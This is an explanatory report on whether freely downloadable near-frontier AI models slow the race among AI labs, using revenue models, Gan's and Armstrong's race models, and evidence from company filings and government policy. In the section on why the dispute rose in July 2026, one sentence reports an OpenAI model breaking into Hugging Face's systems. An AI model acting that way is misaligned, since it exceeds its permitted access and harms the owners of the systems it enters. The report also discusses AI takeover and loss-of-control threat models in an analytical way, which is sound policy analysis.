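# Do free near-frontier AI models calm the race to build the most advanced AI?

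## The claim, the reply and the terms needed to judge them

OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind GPT and Claude, keep their best models on private servers and sell access to them. Other developers publish theirs for anyone to download. The strongest published models, most of them Chinese, trail the best private ones by some months, and people disagree about how this small gap affects the race to build the most advanced AI. Some think a free model almost as good as the best takes away much of the reward for being first, and so gives companies and states less reason to hurry. Others expect free models to make the leaders hurry more, or think the reward was never mainly money.

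Speed matters in this dispute because a company that hurries can endanger others as well as itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), describes companies that each gain from building more advanced AI sooner but bear only part of the danger their speed adds. If free models weaken the companies' desire to get there sooner, they make everyone somewhat safer. That benefit is separate from any other risks of publishing a powerful model.

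### The terms

A large language model is a huge set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts until the model can predict and generate text. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run, whether or not its data and code are public. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* credits Meta's Llama, released in 2023, with making the practice popular. A *closed model* is one that users can reach only through its developer's service or a licensed host, such as Claude, which subscribers can use but not download. An *open-source model* should come with open weights and also enough code and information for outsiders to study how its developer made it. That extra information matters a good deal to researchers but little to this report's question, because a business can use a downloaded model in place of a paid one without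 knowing how it was made.

The models are "free" in the sense that anyone who downloads the weights avoids the cost of research and training. They still pay for the chips and electricity that run the model, or pay a hosting company to run it. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* treats research and training as a fixed cost, which the developer pays once, and running the model as a cost that grows with every answer.

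The *frontier* is the highest capability any developer has reached by a given date. The *public frontier* counts only models that developers have released. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and declined to make it publicly available, for example, the frontier advanced but the public frontier did not.

The *open lag* is the time between a closed model reaching some capability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used an index of general capability to estimate an average lag of four months since January 2026. For cyber skills alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months in October. The *lead* is the time between the first developer reaching some capability and the next developer matching it, whether with an open or a closed model. A company that is six months ahead of the best free model but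 three weeks ahead of its closest paid rival has a lead of three weeks.

A *rent* is profit above what a firm needs to keep supplying its product, earned in this case from having a better model than rivals. For example, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that labs make their money in the few months after a release, before competition emerges and margins shrink. Willison (2026) reproduced the passage in June.

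*Commoditization* is the process by which buyers come to treat rival products as interchangeable, so that price falls towards the cost of supply. Several companies' models can probably build a basic web application, so someone who needs only that has little reason to pay extra for a particular model. Suppliers in such a market can still profit if their costs are lower than their rivals'. Stratechery gives the example of three suppliers who can each make ten units of the same good, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit. If buyers want 25 units at $20, all three charge $20, and the cheapest supplier earns $10 a unit, the middle one $5 and the most expensive nothing. None of them earns the extra profit that comes from having a better product, which is the rent at issue in this dispute.

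In a *winner-take-all* contest, the first to arrive gets nearly the whole prize. A patent race is the textbook case, since an inventor who files second gets no patent but may have spent just as much. Most markets are less extreme. For example, the second-best phone maker can still sell phones.

### The claim as a chain

The claim that free models calm the race has four links, and it needs all of them:

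1. Free models come close to the frontier.
2. Rents fall, because customers can fall back on the free model.
3. Being first is therefore worth less, commercially, to whoever gets there.
4. Developers therefore race less.

A blog post, *How do open AI models affect incentive to race*, derives most of this from a small revenue model. One company sells a closed model. A model that cost x to train is worth f(x) a day to each customer. If the best free model cost x and the company's model cost y, a customer will pay at most f(y) − f(x) a day, the improvement over the free model. With n customers over m days, revenue is nm(f(y) − f(x)), which falls as the free model gets better.

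Suppose the closed model is worth $15 a day to a customer and the free one $10. The company can then charge up to $5 a day. If the free model improves until it is worth $13, the company can charge up to $2. These are only the first two links in the argument, but they would already make the business less attractive to any company deciding whether to start training closed models.

The third link is harder to establish for a company that already has a product. Suppose it could train a successor worth $20 a day. If the free model is worth $10, upgrading raises the company's daily charge from $5 to $10. If the free model is worth $13, upgrading raises it from $2 to $7. The gain is $5 in both cases, so the better free model reduces the company's income but not its incentive to upgrade. That incentive weakens only if the free model is about to pass the company's current product. If the free model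 is worth $17, the company earns nothing from its current product and $3 from the successor, so the gain from upgrading falls from $5 to $3 a day. The post concludes that better open models either reduce the incentive to race or leave it unchanged. It assumes a single closed developer throughout, which it describes as unrealistic.

Imitation can reduce an innovator's earnings and so lead to less investment. Economists call this the Schumpeterian effect; a plainer name is the *rent-destruction effect*. The idea appeared in a US government report some time before it became a public dispute. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a report by NTIA, the agency that advises on telecommunications policy, mentions a possible risk that reliance on open models would weaken incentives for capital-intensive research. It also says open weights are unlikely to change the industry for advanced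 models very much.

Falling rents could also slow development by a second route, in which labs want to race as much as ever but can't afford to. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter article by a supporter of open models, argues that thinner margins leave labs less profit to put into the next model, and that investors who expect lower profits will value the labs at less, which limits what they can raise. The two routes call for different evidence, because a lab that had lost its motive to race would decline money that investors offered for the next model, while a lab that lacked the means would ask for money and fail to get it.

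### The replies

One reply accepts that rents fall but denies the third link. A company deciding whether to invest compares what it would earn with a lead against what it would earn without one. Free models lower both amounts, but if they lower the second by more, a lead becomes more valuable even though the company earns less. The leading labs then respond to thin margins by spending more to offer something the free models do not. Economists call this the *escape-competition effect*, in which a firm invests to gain a lead because rivalry has made standing still unprofitable. The investor Tunguz applies this view to rapid copying by open models, arguing that competition tends to speed up innovation.

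In the revenue model above this does not happen, so the reply needs a further assumption. A commenter on *How do open AI models affect incentive to race* suggested one: the lab cares at least a little about not advancing capabilities as fast as possible. Its first choice is to hold back and keep earning money from its current model. Its second is to push as hard as it can to stay ahead of free models. Its last is to hold back and go bankrupt when the free models catch up. Good free models remove the first choice, so the lab moves to the second. Another participant objected that a mild distaste for progress would not change the model's conclusion, and the commenter agreed that the argument needs a nonlinearity somewhere. Bankruptcy is an obvious candidate, since a firm that faces it has more to lose than the last few dollars of revenue.

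The other reply is that the first three links hold but the fourth does not. On this view, being first may well earn less, but developers were not racing mainly for the earnings. They want the *strategic prize*, meaning the benefits of leading other than product sales, such as faster AI research, control over how AI develops, or military and political power. A free model that halves the price of a chatbot subscription doesn't reduce those benefits. Another commenter on the post contrasted companies with governments. A company's income depends on how much better its model is than the free one, whereas a government might believe that the first country to open up a large enough lead over everyone else wins, economically and militarily. Price competition has little effect on that winner-take-all belief.

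The same commenter also made a stronger claim, that free models could bring new competitors into the race as well as failing to calm the existing ones. A government that thinks it is hopelessly behind may decide to spend its resources elsewhere. If someone then publishes a near-frontier model, that government's researchers can learn from it and come close to the state of the art, so a race that looked lost becomes worth entering.

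A person can accept either reply without the other. The first is about how firms respond to competition, and it would still hold even if every developer cared only about profit. The second is about what developers want, and it would still hold even if thin margins reliably reduced commercial investment. The first two links can also be challenged, mainly by questioning the measurements of how close free models are to the frontier and whether customers who could switch to them actually do.

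### What "racing" means

Developers race when they develop faster, or with less care, than they would choose to if rivals could not overtake them. This is a better definition than speed alone, which is what people on both sides often mean by "race". A company with no rivals might still move quickly, because money next year is worth more than money in ten years. In Gan's model, this kind of impatience accounts for part of each lab's wish to go fast, and competition with other labs adds to it. Free models are relevant to the claim only through their effect on the part that rivalry adds.

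Even with that settled, someone who reports that the race has sped up or slowed down may have any of three quantities in mind.

Spending is the easiest part of the race to observe, especially *capital spending* on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, but it is an imperfect guide to how fast the frontier advances. A developer must divide its chips among serving customers, training stronger models and running safety research, so it can double its data centers to meet customer demand without training a stronger model any sooner. The pace of progress also rises less than proportionally with research spending. For calibration, Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power devoted to capability research only doubles the pace. And a lab that finds a more efficient training method can spend less and move just as fast.

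Speed of the frontier means how quickly the best models improve. In public arguments, people often confuse it with the speed of adoption. According to cloudmagazin (2026), Ball holds that open models get capable AI into people's hands about as fast as closed ones do, but slow the frontier. The objection that open models speed things up because millions of people now use them is about adoption, so it doesn't contradict him.

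Developers also give up care for speed when they cut testing short, leave safety research unfunded or release a model too early. Care and speed can change independently, and policy already treats them separately. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, audits of this kind can lower risk without slowing anyone down.

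Someone can therefore be right about how much labs spend and wrong about how carefully they release models. Suppose free models cut into profits, so that the leading labs build fewer data centers, and also shorten the period in which a new model earns a rent, from eight months to four. A month of safety testing before release then takes up a quarter of that period instead of an eighth. A lab in that position could well spend less and test less, and an observer who looked only at the spending would conclude that the race had calmed. A rich and secure leader could also do the opposite, spending heavily and taking its time over each release.

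### Why July 2026, and how to proceed

The dispute became prominent in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model near the level of the best American ones, and promised to publish its weights within days. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations that depended on frontier AI remaining scarce, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Ball set off a heated exchange by writing that open-weight models deter capital spending. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) traced the new urgency to the narrowing gap and to an incident in the same weeks in which an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

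Judging the claim requires first separating the commercial prize from the strategic one, because free models affect them differently. The next question is what theoretical models of races predict when a prize shrinks, and under which conditions thin margins raise investment. What would count as evidence needs to be settled before looking at any, because a rise in capital spending fits several of the stories above. Capability gaps and prices bear on the first two links, and capital spending after earlier open releases bears on the other two. The motives of the firms and states that give models away help to show whether the supply will last, and operating systems, browsers and generic drugs offer older cases of leaders facing free or cheap rivals. Developers' care needs separate treatment at the end, because a developer with a shorter lead may have less room to slow down, a worry the philosopher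 Nick Bostrom raised in a 2017 paper on openness in AI development.

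## Separating the commercial prize from the strategic one

A developer that leads in AI could gain in several ways, and free models threaten some of those gains much more than others. The commercial prize is revenue from selling access to the best model, plus a hold on users, who tend to stay with a product once they have arranged their work around it. The strategic prize is faster AI research, influence over how AI turns out and, for governments, an advantage in war and spying.

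To see which prize a free model threatens, suppose a lab releases the best model in the world, and four months later someone publishes a free model that is just as good. Four months is about the average lag for open models that Epoch AI estimated for 2026. The lab will have kept working, and may have a better model by then.

| Prize | Does it survive the free model? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model sales | Mostly not | The lab can charge extra for four months. After that it needs a better model to go on charging extra. |
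| Hold on users and distribution | Partly | Customers who have built their work around the product may stay. But rivals can now build similar products on the free model. |
| Faster AI research | Yes, if research gains build on each other | The lab keeps four months of results. Rivals get the same tool, but not the chips to run many copies of it. |
| Influence over how AI turns out | Partly | The lab can still set an example and advise lawmakers. It can't make people who download the free model keep any safeguards. |
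| Military and intelligence advantage | Depends on how sudden the advantage is | A spy agency keeps whatever it learned in four months. Lasting superiority needs a jump that rivals can't match in that time. |

A company can lose the extra charge and still keep its customers. In October 2026 Anthropic published an S-1, the prospectus that a company files in the US before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up 1,300% on a year earlier, and that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. The best free models were only about four months behind at the time, but demand for AI was growing so fast that it's impossible to tell from these figures what Anthropic would have earned without free rivals.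 Its customers may also be easier to lose than the growth suggests, because about 83% of its 2025 revenue came from charges for usage, and customers who pay by usage can usually move work elsewhere without waiting for a contract to end.

### When a four-month lead is worth a lot

The research prize depends on a feedback loop, in which a better model helps its developer build the next one sooner. Suppose lab A is four months ahead of lab B, and each month of work improves a lab's best model by one point, so A leads by four points. Suppose too that a model with 50 points can do much of a lab's research, which raises the pace to four points a month. A reaches 50 first, and by the time B does, four months later, A has 66 points and leads by 16. B then speeds up too, and the lead stays at 16 points. If each better model raises the pace again, the gap in ability keeps growing, even though the gap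 in time is still four months.

A free model mainly helps the labs behind B. If someone publishes a 50-point model four months after A built one, a lab that was a year behind can download it and start working at the faster pace. That brings more labs close to A, but A still has its 16 points.

Anthropic has published data on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's own software in May, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company concedes that lines of code exaggerate the gain. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that they got about four times as much done as they would have without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic also asks each new model to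 speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

In September, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the claim being believed. Still, the numbers are specific and consistent.

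They don't show that leads compound, though. One reason to doubt it is that research needs chips as well as labor. Suppose a project takes six weeks of writing code and reading results, plus four weeks of waiting for experiments to run. AI that does the first part ten times faster cuts the project from ten weeks to a little under five, so the research goes about twice as fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a 2023 blog post, accepts that a six-month lead could matter a lot if AI improved itself fast enough, but doubts that this will happen while computing power is often the limit. Anthropic itself lists shortages of chips and energy among the things that could stall the trend. Judgment about which problems to work on could be another limit, and Anthropic says people still have a clear advantage there.

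Leads also shrink when rivals copy. In *distillation*, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, which takes far less computing power than starting from scratch. Methods also spread when researchers read each other's papers and change employers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at ten times China's, an advantage worth perhaps one to two years, but says most advances in method soon spread between the two countries.

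However, the argument about chips doesn't support the claim that free models calm the race. If chips decide which lab does research fastest, a free model doesn't give rivals the chips they lack. The lab with the most chips keeps its advantage whether or not anyone publishes weights, and it has as much reason as before to buy more.

### Models that only the lab can use

The four-month estimate covers only publicly released models. A lab that wants faster research cares about the model its own staff use, which may be better. The staff Anthropic polled in March were already working with Mythos Preview, a month before the company announced it. If a lab uses a model for three months before releasing it, and a free model matches it four months after release, the lab will have used it for seven months before anyone can download an equivalent.

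Labs keep some models for internal use only. In August 2026 Anthropic described one, Model 2, that it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff were using it heavily for coding and other work. A small gap between free models and the labs' public ones therefore doesn't show that the research prize has gone. A lab could respond to free models by keeping its best models private, because selling access to them would earn less and would give rivals answers to distill. The gap between free and public models would then close, even as free models fell further behind the lab's private ones.

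Anthropic's advantage from unreleased models looked modest last summer. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's own safety report, quotes Anthropic describing Model 2 as only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and as a smaller step than the one to Mythos Preview. Other labs may have unreleased models too, so a lab's hidden lead over free models is weak evidence of how far it leads its closest paid rival.

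### The argument from national stakes

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work, would bring a military advantage comparable only with nuclear weapons. If he is right that countries with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it, the US has to get there first.

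*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out what this argument has to assume. Military ability must jump suddenly, because if it rises gradually, other countries can run their own projects and keep up. The leader must be able to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating, since otherwise the rival can still deter an attack. Rivals must fail to sabotage or bomb the project before it succeeds. And governments must understand all this well enough to act on it.

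The first assumption is the same feedback loop on a national scale. If progress is gradual, a free model released four months later helps other countries keep up, but they could probably have stayed close with their own projects, so there was no decisive prize for it to remove. If progress comes in a sudden jump, a four-month lead may be enough to win before the free model arrives. Either way, free models do little to reduce the prize Aschenbrenner describes.

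Katzke and Futerman think that a government which accepts these assumptions should be afraid to race. An AI powerful enough to overcome a nuclear state would give rivals a reason to attack first, and would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. It would also give whoever ran it enormous power at home. They conclude that each government would rather everyone held back than everyone raced, and will race only if it expects others to. On that view, calming the race requires a way to check that rivals are holding back, which cheaper models don't provide.

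Amodei shares some of Aschenbrenner's premises. In an October 2024 essay, he called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In July 2026, during an argument over whether the US should ban Chinese open-weight models, he published a statement through Anthropic that distinguished two worries. He worried most that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the US has and use it for permanent military superiority or repression. He called it "irrelevant" to that danger whether the developer publishes the weights, and suggested that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. He worried less about misuse and loss of control, but thought open weights could increase those risks because nobody can withdraw them. He wanted to slow China down by limiting chip sales and distillation.

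That statement has a commercial side, since keeping chips from Chinese labs also protects Anthropic from competition. But Amodei opposed the ban, which he said would have protected American AI companies.

### What governments have written and done

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Chiang reproduces, names "global AI dominance" as the president's vision and describes the AI race as America's to win. The plan also supports open-source AI, according to AGORA's database entry *2025 AI Action Plan*. These aims are compatible if dominance partly means that other countries build on American models, but they would be hard to reconcile if officials thought a few months of exclusive access would decide the outcome.

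Officials have treated particular models as more sensitive than that. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports from around the same time that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. In February, President Trump had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. If the reports are right, the agency wanted the model badly enough to work with Anthropic despite the administration's public dispute with the company.

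A short lead may be easiest to use in spying. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks of a program to secure important software. A government with several months of exclusive access to such a model could break into systems before their owners knew what to repair. Once an equally capable free model appeared, defenders could use it to find the flaws, but the government would still have any data it had already copied.

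In September 2026 the White House and six companies agreed on the accord described earlier. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving companies to police themselves. Days later, a headline in The Star read "Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety" (2026), although the White House had just agreed to a hotline with China for AI incidents.

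In 2017, China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. But a country can want to lead an industry without believing that whoever comes second loses everything, so the evidence that the government is after the strategic prize is much stronger for the US than for China.

### What company heads tell the public and investors

Heads of large technology companies often defend their AI spending by comparing the risk of investing too little with the risk of investing too much. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater. If Alphabet built too many data centers, he added, it could find other uses for them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in a September 2025 interview that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being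 late to superintelligence was the bigger risk.

The reasoning in remarks like these applies just as well to an ordinary business, though people sometimes cite them as proof that the companies aren't racing for money. A company that expects an enormous market could risk losing part of what it spends on extra data centers to avoid losing that market by having too few. Free models weaken that argument only if they reduce what the company would lose by being late.

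Amodei (2026) gives a different reason for staying at the frontier in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that he founded Anthropic partly to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices because staff and customers prefer them. He argues that the leading company has more influence on the others, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He also says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. If he means this, lower profits would not remove his reason to lead.

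Anthropic's S-1 presents the research prize to investors as the way to win the commercial one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the core of the business plan was "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds better AI, and that Anthropic expected to lose to rivals if it failed to do this. The filing also gives investors a more ordinary case. By Huxiu's account, Anthropic's computing costs fell from 160% of its revenue in 2025 to 48% in the first half of 2026, and it made its first quarterly operating profit. Investors can read that as a company whose sales are catching up with its spending. But the two prizes are hard to separate, at least for Anthropic, so an investor who cares only about sales also funds the pursuit of the research prize.

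There is good reason to be suspicious of these claims, because a chief executive who needs money benefits if people think the company's product will change history. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei called for slower development, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Mark Riedl, a computing professor quoted by Scientific American, complained that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train" about self-improving AI. The prospectus deserves a little more trust than the essays, since investors can sue if it is misleading. But the threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, so a frightening warning in an S-1 doesn't prove that the people who run the company are worried about it.

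None of this shows what Amodei wants, because his words would help raise money even if he believed all of them. His concern about AI risk also predates the company. What Anthropic has given up is better evidence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government then labeled it a risk to the defense supply chain. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have agreed, although the refusal may have pleased some staff and customers.

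Anthropic's record on speed is more mixed. Mowshowitz read the October filing as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These choices suggest that Anthropic will make some sacrifices for aims other than profit, but they don't show how fast it would go if no rival could overtake it.

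### Why lenders and shareholders still matter

Even a lab that cares only about the strategic prize has to pay for chips. OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, according to a leaked financial statement cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Someone else has to cover that gap, and most investors want a profit. If thinner margins reduce funding, as Interconnects expects, even a lab that cares only about the strategic prize would slow down.

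In a passage that Willison reproduced, Dean Ball wrote that the companies building data centers are counting on customers all over the world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on a data center to serve a hundred approved companies. The commercial prize pays for the chips that a lab would use to pursue the strategic one.

Amodei seems to feel this limit himself. In the 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power for someone who expects such powerful AI within a few years. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary, explains the caution: a company growing tenfold a year fails if it overextends. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion this year, expects $100 billion next year and commits to spending $80 billion on chips. If revenue only reaches $50 billion, the lab owes $30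 billion more than it earned and may go bankrupt despite growing fivefold. A lab that believed only the strategic prize mattered might take that gamble, but Anthropic held back, at least somewhat.

The limit is looser for some developers than for others. Alphabet and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising profits, and a government can use taxes. A lab can also raise money on hopes about the future, so low prices today will stop it only if they change investors' expectations. Anthropic's founders have special shares that let them largely keep control after it goes public, so shareholders who dislike the strategy can't easily vote it down. They can refuse to buy more shares, but that may take a while to have an effect. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, against roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. It could ignore skeptical investors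 for some time, but it will have to get most of the money for those commitments from customers or new investors.

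## Working out what race models predict when the prize shrinks

Economists have modeled races for new technology since at least the 1970s, mostly with patents in mind. Models of AI races add the risk that a developer that hurries will cause a disaster that also ruins its rivals. Five of these race models are relevant to free AI models, though only Gan's deals directly with publishing research. In four of them, halving everything labs earn, whether they win or lose, would not change how they race, as long as they fear disaster only because they would lose earnings. In those four, a free AI model slows the race only if it reduces the gain from winning by a larger proportion than it reduces what a lab earns without winning.

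### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

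A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is enmity, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A smaller prize changes e, because e measures how much a team loses by coming second.

Suppose winning is worth $10 billion, losing $5 billion and disaster nothing. Enmity is the gap between winning and losing divided by the value of winning, or 0.5. If free models cut the winner's earnings to $6 billion and don't change the loser's, enmity falls to about 0.17. If they halve both, it stays at 0.5. If they cut the winner's to $6 billion and the loser's to $1 billion, perhaps because nobody pays for the second-best model when a free one is as good, enmity rises to 0.83. In that last case, teams have more reason to take risks even though the winner earns less. People who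 also fear a disaster for its own sake would be more careful, since lower earnings would matter less relative to the danger.

When no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, all of them choose the same safety level:

safety = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Here n is the number of teams and μ (mu) is the range of capability, so if μ = 1, each team's capability is between 0 and 1. When the range is wide, a team gains little by cutting corners, because differences in capability usually decide the race.

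Three teams with a capability range of μ = 1 and enmity of e = 1 choose a safety level of one third, so the chance of disaster is 67%. Halving enmity doubles the safety level to two thirds. But it falls back to one third if free models also either bring in three more teams or halve the capability range. They might narrow the range because teams that start from the same download are more alike. A free model may therefore make teams safer by lowering enmity, but less safe by adding teams and narrowing the range.

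If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its safety level to 0.1, which would give it a 10% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.2. Both options have an expected value of 0.1, so the runner-up has no reason to take the extra risk. If free models halve both the enmity and the lead, the leader's safety level doesn't change.

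Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risk when they know more about how capable each team is. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability and 67% if everyone knows both. A downloadable model shows rivals what its developer can do, but public tests of closed models already reveal much of the same information.

### Gan's contest between labs

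The 2013 model doesn't include calendar time, so it can't predict how many months a smaller prize would add to the race. Gan models labs during a takeoff period, which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use for research. Doing more research lets a lab finish earlier but leaves less time for safety work to accumulate. A catastrophe at any lab eliminates every lab's payoff.

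The chance that lab n wins the commercial prize is

p(n) = exp(−κT(n)) / [exp(−κT(1)) + … + exp(−κT(N))]

where N is the number of labs, T(n) is the month in which lab n finishes, and κ (kappa) is how much an early finish helps. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(κ). If κ is zero the prize is a lottery, and if it is very large the contest is winner-take-all. Gan sets it at 0.075. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals then wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. A head start of four months, about the average open lag in 2026, raises its chance only to 40%.

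A lab that avoids catastrophe has a business worth B, whether or not it wins. The winner also gets the prize, Π (capital pi). With N labs, the prize's share of the industry's total value is π = Π/(Π + NB).

Gan then asks when a lab would accept one more month of delay. Delay lowers the danger, because labs learn more about safety before they reach each level of capability, but it costs the lab money and a better chance of winning. The *hurdle* is the smallest cut in danger that makes the month worth it, so labs with a higher hurdle race faster. For competing labs,

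racing hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, meaning how much less a lab values money for each month it has to wait. If a common rule set one pace for all the labs, the hurdle would be just r. Gan expresses the danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small. For example, a hazard of 12% means about an 11% chance of catastrophe.

To illustrate the formula, suppose there are three labs, B is $100 billion, Π is $300 billion and r is 0.25%.

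1. When the labs are level, each expects its own $100 billion plus a one-third chance of $300 billion, or $200 billion in total.
2. Finishing a month sooner raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. That is worth $5 billion, or 2.5% of what it expects.
3. Getting the money a month sooner is worth another 0.25%, so a month of delay costs the lab 2.75%.
4. If one lab delays, it removes only about a third of the danger that a delay by all three would remove. A month of delay by everyone would therefore have to cut the danger by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before each lab would choose it on its own.

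Under a common rule, no lab gains on another and the rule reflects the whole danger, so the labs would accept a month of delay if it cut the danger by only 0.25%. A racing lab would need a cut of 8.3%, about 33 times as large, and 7.5 points of that come from the contest between labs.

### A smaller prize against an extra racer

If free models cut the prize from $300 billion to $100 billion, so that Π = B, each lab expects about $133 billion. Finishing a month sooner still adds 1.7 points to its chance of winning, but that is now worth only $1.7 billion, or 1.25% of what it expects. With discounting, a month's delay costs the lab 1.5% of what it expects, and three times that gives a hurdle of 4.5%.

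In Gan's calibration, this leads the labs to cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to about 8%. The takeoff period lengthens from 18 months to 29, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If free models shrink the prize in this way and nothing else changes, they calm the race considerably.

But free models may also help another lab join the race. The formula gives the hurdles below for different prizes and numbers of labs, with κ and r held fixed.

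| Prize | Three labs | Four labs |
|---|---|---|
| Π = 3B | 8.3% | 10.6% |
| Π = 2B | 6.8% | 8.5% |
| Π = B | 4.5% | 5.5% |

If free models remove two thirds of the prize and bring in a fourth lab, the hurdle still falls, from 8.3% to 5.5%. It would take nine labs to bring it back to 8.3%. But if free models remove only one third of the prize, a single extra lab raises the hurdle by more than the smaller prize lowers it. The loss could be that small if two thirds of the prize is strategic, since free models could then destroy the whole commercial part and still leave Π at 2B.

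A free AI model alone is unlikely to add a fourth lab to the race, because the labs in Gan's model all have equal computing power and free weights don't come with chips. New racers are more likely to be governments and large technology companies that can already afford the chips.

The effect of an extra lab on speed also depends on an assumption about danger. In Gan's main version, the total danger at a given pace stays the same however many labs there are, so each of four labs accounts for a quarter of it. Gan also tries a version in which every lab adds its own fixed amount of danger. A fourth lab then slightly lowers the hurdle at the old prize, from 8.3% to 8.0%. Total danger still rises in Gan's calculations, because more labs could cause a catastrophe. The case that extra labs increase the danger is therefore stronger than the case that they make each lab go faster.

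The effect of free models on B, the value a lab keeps if it loses, is harder to predict. If they reduce B and Π in the same proportion, π and the hurdle don't change. If they halve B and leave Π unchanged, the hurdle rises from 8.3% to almost 11%. B could well fall by a larger proportion than Π, because a losing lab might have nothing better to sell than the free model, while the winner can still charge extra for a few months. But a lab with loyal business customers may keep most of B even if it never leads again.

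Free models could also lower κ. If customers can easily switch to a model released later, finishing first does less to determine who wins. Halving κ at the old prize gives the same 4.5% hurdle as cutting the prize to Π = B. People who think free models calm the race could therefore argue that these models make a lead matter less, without having to show that they shrink the eventual prize.

The risk of bankruptcy works against the calming effect. Gan leaves it out, but a steady monthly chance of failing before the finish would affect a lab's choices much as a higher discount rate does. With a 1% chance each month, r would effectively rise from 0.25% to 1.25%, and the hurdle at the smaller prize would rise from 4.5% to 7.5%, removing most of the calming effect. Bankruptcy risk is one possible source of the nonlinearity that the commenter on the revenue model was looking for.

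### When publishing everything slows the race

One of Gan's results seems to strongly support openness. If every lab publishes its research findings as soon as it has them, all labs work from one shared frontier, and competition slows to the pace a common rule would set, even without such a rule.

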